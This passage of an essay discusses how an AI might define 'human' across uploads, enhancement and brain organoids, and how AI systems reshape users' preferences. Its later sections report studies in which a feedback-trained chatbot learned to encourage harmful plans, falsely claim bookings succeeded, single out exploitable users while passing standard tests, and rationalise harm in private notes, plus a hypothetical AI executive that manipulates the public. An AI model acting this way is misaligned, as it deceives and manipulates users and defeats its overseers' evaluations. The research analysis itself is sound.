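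Wentworth wants a model of the woman's values alone because people who are clear about their values still sometimes choose badly when they fail to ask the right questions about the world. His example is an inventor who designs a cheap fusion generator and never asks whether the design could also be used to make bombs. The woman might likewise give permission for ems without asking how many copies the company plans to run. An AI that merely imitated her would repeat her oversights, so he wants one that applies her values while reasoning about the world much better than she does.

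Byrnes doubts that a person's values can be separated from the rest of her thinking. He thinks deciding whether to care about ems involves the same mental activities as making sense of any confusing topic, or even proving a theorem. Wentworth's design would then be a complete humanlike AI, called a subroutine, plus a second AI that consults it. The second AI would be unnecessary if the humanlike one never wanted anything bad or stupid, and might be unable to tell if it sometimes did. Wentworth agreed that the activities overlap a lot but did not change his view.

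Wentworth seems right on the narrow question, since predicting a feeling does not require having it. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn what triggers one. But the AI needs a model of sympathy detailed enough to work on cases with no past verdicts, and Byrnes's doubts are more convincing there. A model that has learned only from the woman's past statements resembles the diary model, which is least reliable on new questions.

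The AI could improve the prediction by modeling her brain in more detail. With enough detail, the model would itself be an emulation of her, and the AI would have created an upload, and perhaps caused the upload distress, to find out whether uploads count as human. A coarser model might avoid this, but nobody knows how coarse it could be and still predict her answer.

Even a perfect prediction might depend, as with Edwin's aeroplane, on how she first met an upload.

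### Two ways to be wrong

An AI that defines "human" too broadly may count emulations that feel nothing as people. It could then let the human population die out while it filled data centres with software, and by its own count the number of people would keep rising. Byrnes's example of the endless Sims game is a crude version of this. Emulations could be far more convincing than game characters, and they might keep saying they were happy.

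An AI that draws the boundary of "human" too narrowly may exclude emulations that do feel. Bradley and Saad use the example of Emma, an emulation, to show how badly she could be treated. OpenMind repeatedly deceives her into thinking that she has escaped, to see what she will do, then erases her memory. It causes her stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. For office work, it keeps resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just returned from a pleasant holiday. One stage of this lasts ten million subjective years but takes just under two calendar years. In the next stage, many copies together go through ten billion subjective years, which is more experience than everyone now alive will have in the coming year.

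The first error would be harder to correct. Once the last humans were gone, nobody would be left with an interest in noticing the mistake. People can stop mistreating emulations when they realise what they are doing, but they can't undo what the emulations have already suffered. It is hard to say which error would be worse overall without knowing how likely emulations are to be conscious and how many there will be.

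The two errors call for different standards of evidence. Bradley and Saad (2024), in the preprint of *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to torment something, but far too low for deciding whether it can take a person's place. If Emma has a 5 per cent chance of being conscious, that is a good reason to treat her decently, but replacing Alice with her would have a 95 per cent chance of leaving nobody there. An AI that uses a single yes-or-no label for both decisions can lower its risk of one error only by raising its risk of the other.

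The standard precautions against a dangerous AI include confining it, watching it and changing its goals. Bradley and Saad argue that doing these things to a being like Emma could easily wrong her. Setting uploads free has dangers too. According to *3. Uploading*, they would be as selfish as other people and could run faster, copy themselves and improve their own minds, so biological humans might be unable to compete. Bradley and Saad think developers should deal with the ethical problems before making such beings, but they do not claim that making them could never be acceptable.

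### Why not say "sentient being"?

A reader of Byrnes's proposal for training an AI on labelled videos suggested dropping the concept of "human". The AI would evaluate plans by whether they increase the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each one is. The reader thought that "sentient" and "conscious" are probably natural abstractions and that "human" is arbitrary and hard to define.

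The proposal is attractive because it protects dogs and makes an upload's species irrelevant. Byrnes agreed that "human flourishing" was only a placeholder and probably not the best goal. But he suspected that a goal becomes riskier to train as its description gets more complicated and clear examples get harder to find. A labeller can point to moments in a video when someone is flourishing, but would find it much harder to label how conscious an octopus is.

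The proposal removes four of the table's columns and keeps only sentience, where nobody knows the answers. Labelled examples would not supply those answers. If labellers mark adults and dogs as sentient and chairs as not sentient, the AI could learn "has a nervous system", "acts as if it can be hurt" or "is organised like something that feels". All three rules fit the examples, but only the last two would count Emma as sentient, and the second would also count a chatbot that begs its users not to close the window.

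The reader foresaw part of this problem, noting that people have often believed in conscious beings that didn't exist, such as spirits. The reader suggested counting only beings with a known and limited physical location. That would exclude spirits but not an emulation without consciousness, which has a location in a data centre.

Even an AI that could detect sentience perfectly might let humans die out. Its goal would be to maximize the total wellbeing of sentient beings, and supporting humans is unlikely to be the most efficient way to do that. The AI might do better by using their resources to run vast numbers of contented digital minds. Some philosophers would accept that outcome, but most people who ask for a safe AI would not.

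Sentience seems more useful as a limit on the AI's actions than as something to maximise. A rule against causing suffering in anything that may well be sentient would protect Emma without giving the AI a reason to replace anyone with her. The AI would still have to decide whether scanning Alice's brain would kill her.

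## How far can a person be altered and still count?

An upload would obviously be a new kind of being, but other edge cases could arrive too gradually for anyone to notice. Some deaf people already hear through implants that stimulate the auditory nerve. Suppose a woman gets one and later replaces it with a model that picks up sounds beyond the range of human hearing. Gene therapy then slows her ageing, and a chip takes over part of her memory. By the end of her life, most of her thinking runs on hardware connected to her brain. Her children inherit edited genes and make further changes to their own children. None of these changes looks large enough to turn a human into something else, yet a distant descendant may share very little with the people in the AI's training examples.

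### One small step at a time

This is the puzzle of the heap again, as in the gradual replacement of Dave's brain. Philosophers call an argument of this form a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs three things:

- a series of cases, ordered along some dimension that decides whether the word applies;
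- neighbouring cases so similar that if the word applies to one, it seems to apply to the other (a property called *tolerance*);
- a word that is true of the first case and false of the last.

Ruth's family clearly meets the second condition. Whether it meets the third is disputable, because someone who thinks even the last descendant is human will not find that conclusion paradoxical.

The argument also works in reverse. If the last descendant isn't human, then undoing one small change won't make them human, nor will undoing the next, and so on until we conclude that Ruth was never human. The order of the questions can therefore affect what an AI learns by asking people. If it starts with Ruth and asks about one change at a time, a labeller who wants to be consistent will keep answering "human", but if it starts with the last descendant, the same labeller may keep answering "not human".

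Evolution has already produced a series like this. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years, but presumably no mother of an earlier species gave birth to the first human.

Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, if the last descendant isn't human, one particular change made the difference, and which one it was depends on how people are disposed to use the word "human". In Delia Graff Fara's version, the boundary also shifts with the speaker's interests, so it never falls between the two cases the speaker is comparing. That would explain why each change looks harmless when we consider it.

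Supervaluationists think instead that usage leaves the boundary unsettled. They call a statement true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. These ways of making "human" precise are much like candidate extensions, and supervaluationists do not choose among them. So an AI that adopted either theory would still not know at which step, if any, to stop treating Ruth's family as human.

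### Where to measure from

A system could avoid the paradox by using a fixed rule, such as a similarity threshold. Suppose it describes everything using 100 yes/no features. A typical adult has all 100, other ordinary people have at least 97, and chairs have none. The system counts something as human if it matches a reference case on at least 80 features. Each step in Ruth's family removes five more of the original features.

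The reference case could be the typical adult from the original examples, which makes the concept *anchored*, or the latest case that the system accepted as human, which makes it *updated*.

| Steps taken | Match with typical adult | Anchored verdict | Match with latest accepted case | Updated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | Human | 95 | Human |
| 4 | 80 | Human | 95 | Human |
| 5 | 75 | Not human | 95 | Human |
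| 10 | 50 | Not human | 95 | Human |
| 20 | 0 | Not human | 95 | Human |

The anchored concept excludes the family at the fifth step, although that step is no bigger than the fourth. The training examples don't support a threshold of 80 over others, because any threshold from 1 to 97 labels every ordinary person and every chair correctly. Depending on the threshold, the concept can start excluding the family as early as the first step or as late as the twentieth.

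If an AI's goal is to keep as many humans in existence as possible, the fifth step lowers its count by one, just as a death would. The AI therefore has as much reason to prevent the treatment as to prevent a murder. If it foresees the whole series, it may block the first implant. If it fails to stop the fifth step, it no longer has a reason to protect the person who took that step.

Replacing the threshold with a sliding score would remove the sudden break, but not the AI's incentive to prevent alterations. Each step would reduce the AI's count of humans by 0.05, so twenty people who each took one step would count as one death. This is a small-scale version of Byrnes's worry that an AI might stop people and their societies from ever changing.

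If an AI updates its concept of "human" after each alteration, it never has a reason to object to the next one. But after twenty alterations, the concept covers a being with none of the original features. A chair fits that description equally well, so the AI would have to count chairs as human too, which contradicts its training labels. An AI that would benefit from a wider concept could even create the intermediate cases itself.

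The updated concept also eventually excludes ordinary people. After five steps, a typical adult matches the latest accepted case on only 75 features and falls below the threshold. The designers could prevent this by keeping every accepted case as a reference, but then the concept could only grow.

A better threshold would not solve either problem. The rule treats all 100 features as equally important, so losing a little toe could count as much as losing the ability to feel anything. To improve the rule, the designers would have to decide which changes matter, which is largely what philosophers debate about human enhancement.

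### Could enhancement end humanity?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Transhumanism* (2004) that equal rights rest on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, which he thinks would modify that essence. He asks what rights enhanced people would claim, and what rights they would have compared with those left behind. He also argues that our good and bad traits are closely connected, so that without jealousy, for example, there would be no love, and nobody could remove one trait and foresee the result. In his view, the project is dangerous partly because it seems reasonable in small steps.

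The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that enhanced people, and even "posthumans" with abilities far beyond ours, could have the same moral status as we do. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), he suggests that Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that admitting new members must push others out. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and Bostrom sees no reason why another extension would push anyone out. He also says that dignity depends on what we are and could become, not on our pedigree or causal origin, a passage that *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, in First Things, quotes in order to criticise it.

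The history supports Bostrom less strongly than he suggests. The people those societies admitted had the same range of abilities as existing members, whereas enhanced people might outcompete everyone else. But Fukuyama's position has a more basic weakness, because he never identifies the essence precisely enough to tell which change would remove it. Bostrom notes that Fukuyama elsewhere calls it "Factor X". An AI could not protect Factor X without knowing what to look for, and its designers could not label examples of people who had lost it.

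Some bioethicists also fear that posthumans and ordinary humans would become separate species and try to kill or enslave each other. Bostrom thinks a continuum is more likely, with enhanced people overlapping unenhanced ones. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, and that laws and institutions help prevent this. A continuum might well make war less likely, but it would also make "human" harder to define, because it would begin to fill the gap that Armstrong observed has helped make human rights fairly easy to extend.

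The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes a middle position. He accepts *moderate* enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and rejects *radical* enhancement, which goes far beyond them. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), a critical discussion of Agar's work, describes running 100 metres in 9.2 seconds with the help of a drug as a borderline case and running like a cheetah as clearly radical. Agar accepts that the distinction may be vague but thinks we should still reject the clear cases of radical enhancement, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Truly Human Enhancement*.

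Agar's definition depends on whether "currently" refers to a fixed date or moves forward with each generation. Jeanne Calment (1875–1997) lived to 122. Suppose that each generation raises the longest human lifespan by 10 per cent, and that an increase of this size counts as close to what is currently possible. After ten generations, the longest lifespan is about 316 years. That is radical by today's standard, even though no generation made a radical change by its own. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper inspired by Agar's account, recommends something similar, presenting a series of moderate enhancements as a non-radical path for transhumanists.

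Agar argues against radical enhancement mainly on the grounds that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans but may have no value for members of another species. He defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers. Blackford doubts this, arguing that the barriers would be mostly psychological and that people who had stopped ageing could still have children with people who hadn't. He also argues that human values need not include staying human, because it may be part of our nature to resent our limits.

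Blackford's reply succeeds against the breeding test, but Agar also argues, without relying on that test, that radical enhancement may change the standards by which a person judges the result. Someone who lived for a thousand years might become terrified of accidents and lose interest in the people and causes they once loved, and still be glad of the change. IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* reproduces Bostrom's answer that some things might be good for us even though we could enjoy or even understand them only after becoming posthuman. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar thinks that people who don't expect to be radically enhanced may reject the verdict of an enhanced judge who finds their love for a spouse, or for Jane Austen's novels, worthless.

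Bostrom seems right about moral status and Agar about what people have reason to want. If Ruth can still suffer and make plans after her last treatment, it is hard to see why she would have lost her claim to protection. But it doesn't follow that an AI should encourage others to take the same treatments, even if it correctly predicts that they would approve afterwards. It is also unclear whether a wish produced by the treatment is really the person's own. An AI with the goal "protect humans" could therefore keep protecting altered people without trying to promote or prevent alteration.

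### The company that made teddy bears

Something that plainly isn't a person can also become more human by gradual steps. Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a product partway through such a change. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximise the value of its stock, using examples of good and bad business decisions and the changes in share price that followed. Armstrong assumes that the designers have ruled out crude failures, such as hacking the stock ticker.

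The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It distributes prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. As the AI had planned from the start, the public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. Their rarity gives the shareholders prestige, and the teddies are supportive listeners and excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

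Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous. It lies outside both the AI's training distribution and what he calls the *human training distribution*, the real and imagined situations about which people already have at least vague preferences. He says he needs to think more and know more. The AI manipulated people but broke no law. The use of human brain tissue makes him uncomfortable, but the teddies aren't human, and people already keep less sentient beings as pets. Much would depend on whether the teddies can suffer and what they want.

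Armstrong finds two kinds of model splintering in the story. One concerns the AI's goal. In the training examples, a higher share price always meant more value for shareholders, but here the AI benefits the shareholders while the price falls to zero. He considers this unexpected but not morally surprising, because people can estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare it with the lost share value. That comparison may be harder than he suggests, because the teddies are valuable partly for their rarity, which exists only because the AI provoked a ban.

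The other is whether it is moral to make the teddies at all. No existing category quite fits, so people use analogies: the use of human tissue, the relationship between master and servant, or a slippery slope. The designers can't correct the AI by giving it the right label, because they don't have one yet. Armstrong admits that people's answers may depend on which analogy occurs to them first, but he thinks they usually avoid disastrous ones, and that an aligned AI needs the same skill. This is a modest standard, and he accepts that people sometimes extend their values in actively evil directions.

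A superintelligent AI could not avoid such questions by refusing to make teddies itself. In Armstrong's example, it might hire someone who then spends the salary on making them. It could hire someone else at a higher cost, but it would first have to decide whether preventing the teddies was worth the extra money.

A commenter on the story suggested altering the teddies bit by bit, like replacing the planks of the ship of Theseus, until they were people brought back from the dead. A system that had labelled the original teddies "not human" and updated its concept at every step would still label those people "not human".

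### Brain tissue in the laboratory

The nearest existing case is the neural organoid, a lentil-sized ball of brain tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells. It is a brain model, unlike the embryo models that the ISSCR's 2025 update covered. The largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California. A human brain has nearly 90 billion. Organoids can't grow beyond a few millimetres without blood vessels, which researchers are trying to supply. Researchers also join organoids into "assembloids" and transplant organoids into the brains of living animals.

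Some products already use such tissue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report of May 2026, describes a computer containing living neurons that sells for about $35,000. A Swiss company rents out remote access to neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and doesn't ask users what they plan to do with them. In one experiment, researchers turned Braille letters into patterns of electrical stimulation and used software to identify the letters from the organoids' responses. The software was right about 61 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent when it combined data from several.

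Scientists broadly agree that current organoids aren't sentient. These organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many researchers think consciousness in mammals requires, and they have no body or senses unless someone transplants them. But there is no agreed test for sentience, and the Asilomar Conference report points out that honeybees, which have fewer neurons than some organoids, may be sentient.

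British law on human tissue doesn't cover material that researchers create from human cells outside the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concludes that neural organoids are models of the brain rather than brains, and that new legislation would be premature. It recommends creating best-practice guidance, developing a framework for recognising when a model might be sentient, and keeping the need for a law under review. Discussions about the guidance had begun by July 2026, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

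Present oversight can miss a large change made in small steps, which is a form of the sorites problem. University committees mostly judge one proposed experiment at a time, and the Asilomar Conference report warns that they have no way to track how advances add up across many laboratories. Each committee could reasonably approve an organoid slightly more complex than the last one. Participants at the meeting therefore proposed fixed triggers based on combinations of size, complexity and function. Crossing one would require an ethical review, however small the latest step had been, but would not decide the case automatically. The participants also suggested comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are better understood.

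## Do preferences that an AI has shaped still count as the person's own?

An AI can change what people want through what they read, hear and talk about, without implants, drugs or edited genes. A person changed this way is plainly still human, but an AI with the goal "give humans what they want" has to decide whether to act on the new wishes or the old ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Calming her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does, so the assistant calms her worries. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied.

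The assistant's training data could not have shown that this was a mistake, because a high rating looks the same whether the assistant satisfied a preference or replaced it with one that was easier to satisfy. This problem hardly arises with ordinary tools. A map doesn't change where its user wants to go, so she will be satisfied with it only if it helps her get there. An AI that can change her preferences can also get a high rating by giving her ones that are easier to satisfy, which may take less effort than satisfying the ones she had.

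### A reward function that moves

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn reward, and the usual mathematical model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a whole family. Their model has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates things.
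- *A*, the actions open to the AI.
- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′.
- *R*_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that the person would give to that step when in cognitive state θ.

The AI's actions can therefore change the person doing the rating. In the model, any version of the person can also rate any step, including steps that version never lives through. To give the AI a goal, the designers must decide which version's ratings count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide this.

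Suppose an AI chooses once, at the start of a ten-year period, whether to influence a woman called Maya or leave her alone. If it leaves her alone, she won't change. She now rates a year of her life without the influence 5 and a year with it 2. After the influence has changed her, she would rate a year with it 9. The change takes a year, so her present ratings still apply in the first year.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Influence | Leave alone | What the AI does |
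|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Maya as she is in each year | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | 50 | Influences her |
| Final | Maya as she is at the end | 90 | 50 | Influences her |
| Initial | Maya as she is at the start | 20 | 50 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Maya as she would have been without the AI | 20 | 50 | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Maya as she is in each year, but the AI may not alter how she develops | Not allowed | 50 | Leaves her alone |
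| Myopic | Maya as she is now, for the next year only | 2 | 5 | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Present Maya objects | Always allowed | Leaves her alone |

The version of Maya whose preferences take priority could be an idealised one, who knows more and thinks more clearly than the real Maya. Nobody has the idealised Maya's ratings, so the example doesn't show what she would choose.

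Under the real-time objective, whether the AI influences Maya depends on how far ahead it plans. Over one year, influencing her scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 5. Over two years, the totals are 11 and 10, and the gap keeps widening after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which there are two cognitive states and the person can't return to the first after entering the second. In these cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if their average rating afterwards can be higher than any average available without the influence.

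### What goes wrong with each objective

Most of the objectives leave Maya alone, which may look like the safe answer, but Carroll and colleagues find a fault in all eight.

They compare the real-time objective to recommender systems that learn from clicks, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The final objective is even more permissive, because the AI has to please only the person who exists at the end. The usual way of training chatbots resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

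Judging by initial preferences can keep a person from changing. If the designers had measured Maya's preferences after someone else had influenced her, the AI would work to preserve that influence, even if she began to change her mind. This objective also doesn't reliably protect the initial preferences themselves. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. The AI pushes him into poetry because that is what he wants. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps pushing because the earlier Derek would have approved. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, since without the AI he would have kept his ambition. The privileged objective does too, if the designers chose the ambitious Derek's preferences as the standard.

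A myopic AI ignores the future, so it can't plan to benefit from changing people, though it may still change them. Clickbait, for example, gets a good rating today but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the site shows them afterwards.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid these faults by being very cautious. ParetoUD first discards any policy that some reachable version of the person rates below inaction. Of the rest, it accepts only policies that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. In many of the examples, only inaction is left. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and relatives through changes in their preferences without a theory of how to do it.

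A further example suggests that no better formula exists. An AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Beforehand, he rates being exposed −100 and being left alone 10, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates being exposed 100 and being left alone −100. Another AI works as a personal trainer for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and can nudge her to exercise. Her ratings of being nudged and being left alone match Bob's, both before and after. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but the two cases have identical states, actions and ratings, so any rule that uses only those must treat them alike. The model could be expanded to record that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all such information in practice, and it would have to come from a source other than the person's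 ratings.

### Is there an untouched preference to return to?

Several of the objectives rely on a comparison with what the person would have wanted without the AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology and economics to reject the idea that people have fixed preferences that exist before anyone measures them. People like a medical treatment better when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the odds are the same. After a difficult choice, they tend to value the option they took more and the other one less. So even asking Maya to rate her life might change her rating.

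Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how people's preferences develop, instead of trying to satisfy the ones they have at a given moment. They think an AI's influence should keep a person's values coherent and well informed, within bounds that prevent manipulation. It should also leave the person more capable, and the person should endorse the result on reflection. The proposal fits what societies already do, since schools try to teach fairness and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. But it is more a list of things to test for than a solution, and endorsement on reflection is one of the hardest to test.

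Their evidence also weakens the case for treating inaction as a neutral default. A news feed has to show something, and whatever it shows will affect its readers. Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default for their own clickbait example, and they admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

### Why behaviour can't reveal the real wish

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an AI can't separate a person's real preferences from mistakes and outside influence by observation alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows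 π perfectly, so more data can't help.

Every possible reward function then belongs to some compatible pair, because one planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given, so behaviour alone can't rule out any of them.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, as it did with Harman's two formulas. But some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- She wants nothing at all and just happens to behave as she does.
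- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to perform exactly the actions she performs.
- She is perfectly irrational. She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so a program for any compatible pair can be turned into a program for π by adding a little code. This means no compatible pair can have a description much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd explanation is close to this minimum because it needs only π and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation has to include far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

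The last step is argued, not proved, because nobody can write down the sensible explanation and measure its complexity. The other steps assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short. But it is very hard to escape one part of the result, which is that simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from what they most want to avoid. If the reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So a second person who wants the opposite of everything the first person wants, and plans in the opposite way, behaves identically. Describing the second person takes little more than two extra minus signs.

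The same ambiguity affects preferences that an AI has shaped. Suppose the AI influences Maya and she starts to behave differently. She may be acting rationally on a new preference, or she may still have her old preference but the AI has overridden her ability to act on it. Both explanations predict everything she does.

An AI that is unsure between them may have a reason to interfere. Let ε be the probability it gives to the new preference being really hers, and treat the ratings as totals. Leaving her alone is worth 5 either way. Influencing her is worth

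9ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + 7ε,

which is more than 5 only if ε is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. But the AI can choose which wish to create. If it finds one that it can satisfy to the value of 900, with the old rating still at 2, it gains whenever ε is above about 0.33 per cent. An AI that was 99 per cent sure the wish would not be hers would create it anyway.

Because of the theorem, the AI needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Many existing methods assume that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This is a normative assumption, but it gives wrong answers because human errors are systematic. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions an AI could use.

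An AI could also examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman with a strong poker hand who wants either to take her opponent's money or to flatter him by letting him win. Either aim could lead her to match his bet, but her reasoning would differ. If she matched it because she judged from her cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she ignored her cards and inferred from his confidence that she would lose, she wants to flatter him. To use this method on a real brain, an AI would have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented the man's confidence, and that also requires an assumption.

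### What chatbots learn from users' ratings

Whether training actually produces manipulation is an empirical question. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it on a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already gone through safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, which were themselves language models, and trained it repeatedly on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

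- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for harmful plans such as drug use or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim success, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
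- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever users believed, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

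The attempted remedies worked poorly. Safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to 75 per cent of the training data. Another remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead, which is a small, clear example of making a preference easier to satisfy. The filter caught false statements but missed questions that made no false claim, such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

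The study has no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. Much of the behavior the chatbot learned also exploited wishes people already had rather than creating new ones. The advice and booking settings come closest to shaping preferences, but each conversation in them lasted only two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm. The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate from ratings, but they provide little evidence about influence over months.

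*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account of improving commercial chatbots with real users, reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so training on the signal would have rewarded flattery. The developers used these models only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

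Longer exposure to an AI can change what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 participants. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking versions, participants' desire to continue the conversations stopped matching how much they enjoyed them, a pattern associated with dependence. The month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

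*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's everyday conversations with an AI assistant. Some users adopted false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, and then ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. Other users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study found no confirmed case of someone acting on value judgments that the assistant had distorted. But it could detect regret only when users told the assistant about it, and a person whose values had shifted might feel no regret.

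### Three tests for a legitimate change

Some changes of preference deserve respect even if an AI helped to cause them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know what caused a change before they can classify it as legitimate or illegitimate. If someone changes their mind after thinking through all the available information, for instance, the later judgment should probably count. Three tests of legitimacy seem natural, but each has counterexamples.

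**Endorsement beforehand.** Under this test, a change is legitimate if the person would have approved of it in advance. Diana's exercise fails because she doesn't want the nudge while she is tired. Bad influence can also pass the test. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Charlie who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. The chatbot could strengthen those patterns with his full approval, even though he would have come to question them if he hadn't used it.

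Under the test of **later endorsement**, a change is legitimate if the person is glad of it afterwards. Bob is glad to be a conspiracy theorist, so he passes, as would most of the real users who acted on false beliefs. This is the easiest test to cheat, because an AI that can create a wish can often make the person approve of it too.

The **transparency** test counts a change as legitimate if the person understands how the AI is bringing it about, but this understanding seems neither sufficient nor necessary. Suppose a companion app truthfully tells a lonely man that it will learn which messages make him open it and send more of them until he checks it every hour. He finds this amusing and agrees. A month later he can't leave his phone alone, even though he understood the process. Children, meanwhile, pick up a sense of fairness from their parents by a process that neither could explain,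 and few people would call the result illegitimate. An AI's own explanation may also be unreliable. When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative chatbot write private notes before answering, it nearly always used them to justify the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

Requiring all three would block Diana's nudge and most of childhood education. Yet it would allow the companion app if the man said at the end that he couldn't do without it, because he agreed beforehand and knew what was happening. The difference between liking and wanting suggests that a better check in his case is whether the new wish has brought him any enjoyment or improved his life. But that check would override Derek, who wanted poetry even though he knew it wouldn't make him happy. Choosing between Derek's ambition and his happiness requires another normative assumption.

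The tests also matter for the goal "protect humans" if an AI is supposed to let people decide who counts as human. If uploads are easier to keep safe than people with bodies, an AI that aims for a high count of protected humans has a reason to persuade the public that uploads are human, whether or not they are. The public might welcome the discussion, know that the AI was behind it, and be glad afterwards to have changed its mind.

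## Can a system notice that a case is ambiguous?

An AI can leave a hard case to people only if it notices that the case is hard. An ordinary classifier doesn't flag such cases, because it scores an upload the same way it scores any other input.

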